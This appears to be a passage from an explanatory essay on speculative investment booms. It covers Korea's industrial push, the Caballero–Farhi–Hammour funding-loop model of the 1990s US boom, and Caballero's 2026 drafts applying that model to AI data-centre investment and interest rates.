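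The drive coincided with other changes that could have produced lasting growth. The government built industrial complexes, promoted exports and cut import tariffs, and foreign demand rose by 48 per cent relative to domestic demand between 1972 and 1980. Choi and Shim calculate that the push would have had 15 per cent less effect if foreign demand had stayed at its 1972 level, and no effect if heavy industry could not have traded between Korean regions, because firms would have been too small to profit from the new technology. This may help explain why similar policies elsewhere disappointed. VoxDev's *Manufacturing revolutions*, a summary of Lane's study, notes that industrial policies in Latin America and Africa have a poor reputation. Researchers have good reason to study Korea, but they chose a famous success, so their findings may not apply elsewhere.

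### The American boom of the 1990s

The government drove the investment push in Korea, while Caballero, Farhi and Hammour (2006) argue in *Speculative Growth* that the stock market drove the one in the United States two decades later. In their account, a feedback loop between investment and the supply of funds explains how share prices and investment could rise so far together and then collapse in 2000–2001 without a shock of matching size.

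1. Investors become optimistic, and share prices rise above what it would cost to build the companies' assets again. If a machine costs 100 and adds 120 to a firm's market value, the firm has a reason to buy more machines and can sell shares to pay for them.
2. Investment and output grow.
3. Saving grows with them. Households earn more, tax revenue moves the government's budget towards surplus, and foreign money flows in. Equipment also becomes cheaper, so a given amount of saving buys more of it.
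4. Eventually the supply of funds grows by more than firms' demand for them, and interest rates fall.
5. At lower interest rates, the same profits justify higher share prices, so the early optimists turn out to have been at least partly right.

Suppose that before the boom a machine costs 100 and earns 6 a year, and the interest rate is 6 per cent. After the boom there are many more machines, and each earns only 4. At the old interest rate nobody would pay 100 for one, but if the rate has fallen to 4 per cent, a machine is again worth 100. Both situations can last, with investors paying about 17 times earnings in the first and 25 times in the second.

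Starting a boom is harder, because it needs funds before the extra saving appears. Interest rates therefore rise at first, while new machines reduce what each machine earns. Investors will accept this only if they also gain from rising share prices. If firms could expand instantly at no extra cost, there would be no such gains, because no one would pay more for an installed machine than a new one costs. If rapid expansion were extremely expensive, only enormous gains could justify it. Caballero and colleagues find that staying put and starting the boom are both equilibria only when the cost of expanding quickly is moderate. A sunspot can then end a boom by leading investors to expect the economy to return to its old state. They stop investing, and the economy does return to that state.

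The main evidence is that the inflation-adjusted interest rate on ten-year US government bonds was about 2 percentage points lower on average in the 1990s than in the 1980s. Caballero and colleagues estimate that lower rates explain more than half of the rise in broad share valuations in the late 1990s, and 80 per cent or more if investors also came to demand less compensation for risk. They admit that including this second factor is somewhat circular.

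The fall in interest rates fits the loop, but it is weak evidence that the boom lowered rates, because the comparison starts in a decade when the Federal Reserve had raised them sharply to bring down inflation. The aftermath fits less well. A crash should eventually return the economy to the state with expensive funds, but US long-term rates were lower in the decade after the crash than in the 1990s. Caballero and colleagues set out to find a rational path close enough to events to confuse intelligent investors, and they do not claim to have measured anything with the model. They think some irrational exuberance was very likely present too.

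A boom produces budget surpluses, which tempt politicians to cut taxes or spend more. The theory implies that doing so could end the boom if the surpluses supply the saving that keeps interest rates low.

### The AI investment boom

Caballero has since applied the funding loop to artificial intelligence in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), whose central argument changed during the year. The May draft cites an estimate by Van Nieuwerburgh that planned US data centres, with their power supply and computers, could cost about $8.2 trillion between 2026 and 2032. That is 2.8 per cent of GDP a year, compared with 2.4 per cent for the railways in their day.

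AI enters the model as capital that can do workers' tasks. Ordinarily, the more machines there are for each worker, the less an extra machine earns. But a data centre that does the work of people also adds to the labour that ordinary machines need, so the return on capital stays level while AI spreads. It starts falling again once AI runs into limits such as power, data or companies' ability to use it. Meanwhile, income shifts from workers to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of it as they get richer. The interest rate they require falls as their wealth grows:

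R = ρ / (1 + λW)

where ρ is the rate they would require with no wealth, W is their wealth, and λ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If λ is zero, the required rate never falls and the economy has only one long-run state.

This complementarity works through the cost of borrowing. In the two-firm game, a partner's investment made a firm's own project succeed, whereas here other firms' data centres may reduce what a firm earns from its own. Suppose a data centre returns 7 per cent a year when there are few and 6 per cent when there are many, and that borrowing costs 8 per cent in the first case and 5 per cent in the second. Each firm does better to build only if the others have built, even though their data centres lower its return. A firm can decide by forecasting the interest rate, without working out what any particular rival intends.

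In the drafts from January and May, this feedback led to several rational equilibria. If investors coordinated on an optimistic forecast, share prices jumped, firms invested, saving rose and interest rates fell, as the investors had expected. A loss of confidence partway through could reverse the process and be equally self-fulfilling. Caballero called this "a possibility argument" and did not present it as proof that current prices were rational.

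The draft of 11 June abandoned that account. Both long-run states remain, but rational investors in the low state can no longer reach the high one by themselves. Investment uses up resources that owners would otherwise consume, and the price of capital that suits a capital-rich economy is too high for a capital-poor one. The economy moves to the high state only if investors overestimate the return for a while.

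| | January and May 2026 | From June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **What starts the boom** | Investors agree on an optimistic forecast that can come true | Investors overestimate the return on capital |
| **Rational paths from the low state** | One to each state | Only the path that stays there |
| **Effect of a fall in prices during the boom** | Can return the economy to the low state | Returns it to the low state only if capital is still below a threshold |

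The earlier drafts used an approximate rule for owners' spending, while the later ones derive it from what is left after investment. This may be why the answer changed, in which case the self-fulfilling boom was less robust than it first looked.

In the illustrative numbers for the new version in Caballero's draft of 24 June, the high state has a third more capital than the low one, an interest rate of 2.6 per cent instead of 3.0, and wages about 3.6 per cent higher, although workers' share of income falls from 67 to 62 per cent. The threshold lies about 11 per cent above the initial capital stock. If the price of capital is 5 per cent above the level at which firms only replace what wears out, capital grows by about 2 per cent a year and reaches the threshold in five and a half years. At 10 per cent above, it takes just under three years. If investors lose their optimism after four years,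 the first economy returns to where it started, while the second, already past the threshold, continues to the high state.

Caballero describes this as a race between accumulation and learning. In the example, investors begin by overestimating annual returns by 5 percentage points and are still 3.3 points too optimistic after ten years of disappointing returns. If they learned faster, the boom could end too early. Under Caballero's July revision, these investors can also be read as having made a reasonable bet on a new technology that turned out worse than they had grounds to expect.

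In this version, Caballero's investors expect an extra return that never arrives, so their beliefs are not strictly self-fulfilling, although the capital they paid for remains. By contrast, the two firms that invested at θ = 0.6 were right about each other and made the profit they expected. Workers cannot lose in the model because wages never fall below their initial level, even if the boom fails. But the model has no unemployment or defaults, so this result is weak evidence about how an actual crash would affect workers.

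A fall in AI share prices would not by itself show whether the boom rested on self-fulfilling confidence, sound prospects or a mistake. In the June version, prices must fall whether the boom succeeds or fails. A fall could come from a loss of confidence without any bad news, or from a change in fundamentals. In the May draft, higher borrowing costs or faster obsolescence can eliminate the high state, and then no amount of confidence would sustain it.

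Interest rates offer a better test. If people simply expected AI to make them much richer, they would save less today and long-term rates would rise. In Caballero's model, rates rise during the boom but are lower once the economy has settled in the high state. The July revision cites a 2025 study by Andrews and Farboodi, which found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the release of major AI models. This counts against the simplest explanation, that people were responding to good news about growth. However, yields would also fall if households feared for their jobs and saved more.

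The most informative evidence would come after a fall in prices. If investors merely made a mistake, firms should let surplus data centres run down as their chips wear out. If AI capital is profitable enough by itself, firms should keep replacing it even if funds become no cheaper. The funding loop requires that owners of AI capital save a growing share of their income, that long-term interest rates settle below their level before the boom, and that firms maintain the larger stock of capital only because funds have become cheaper.
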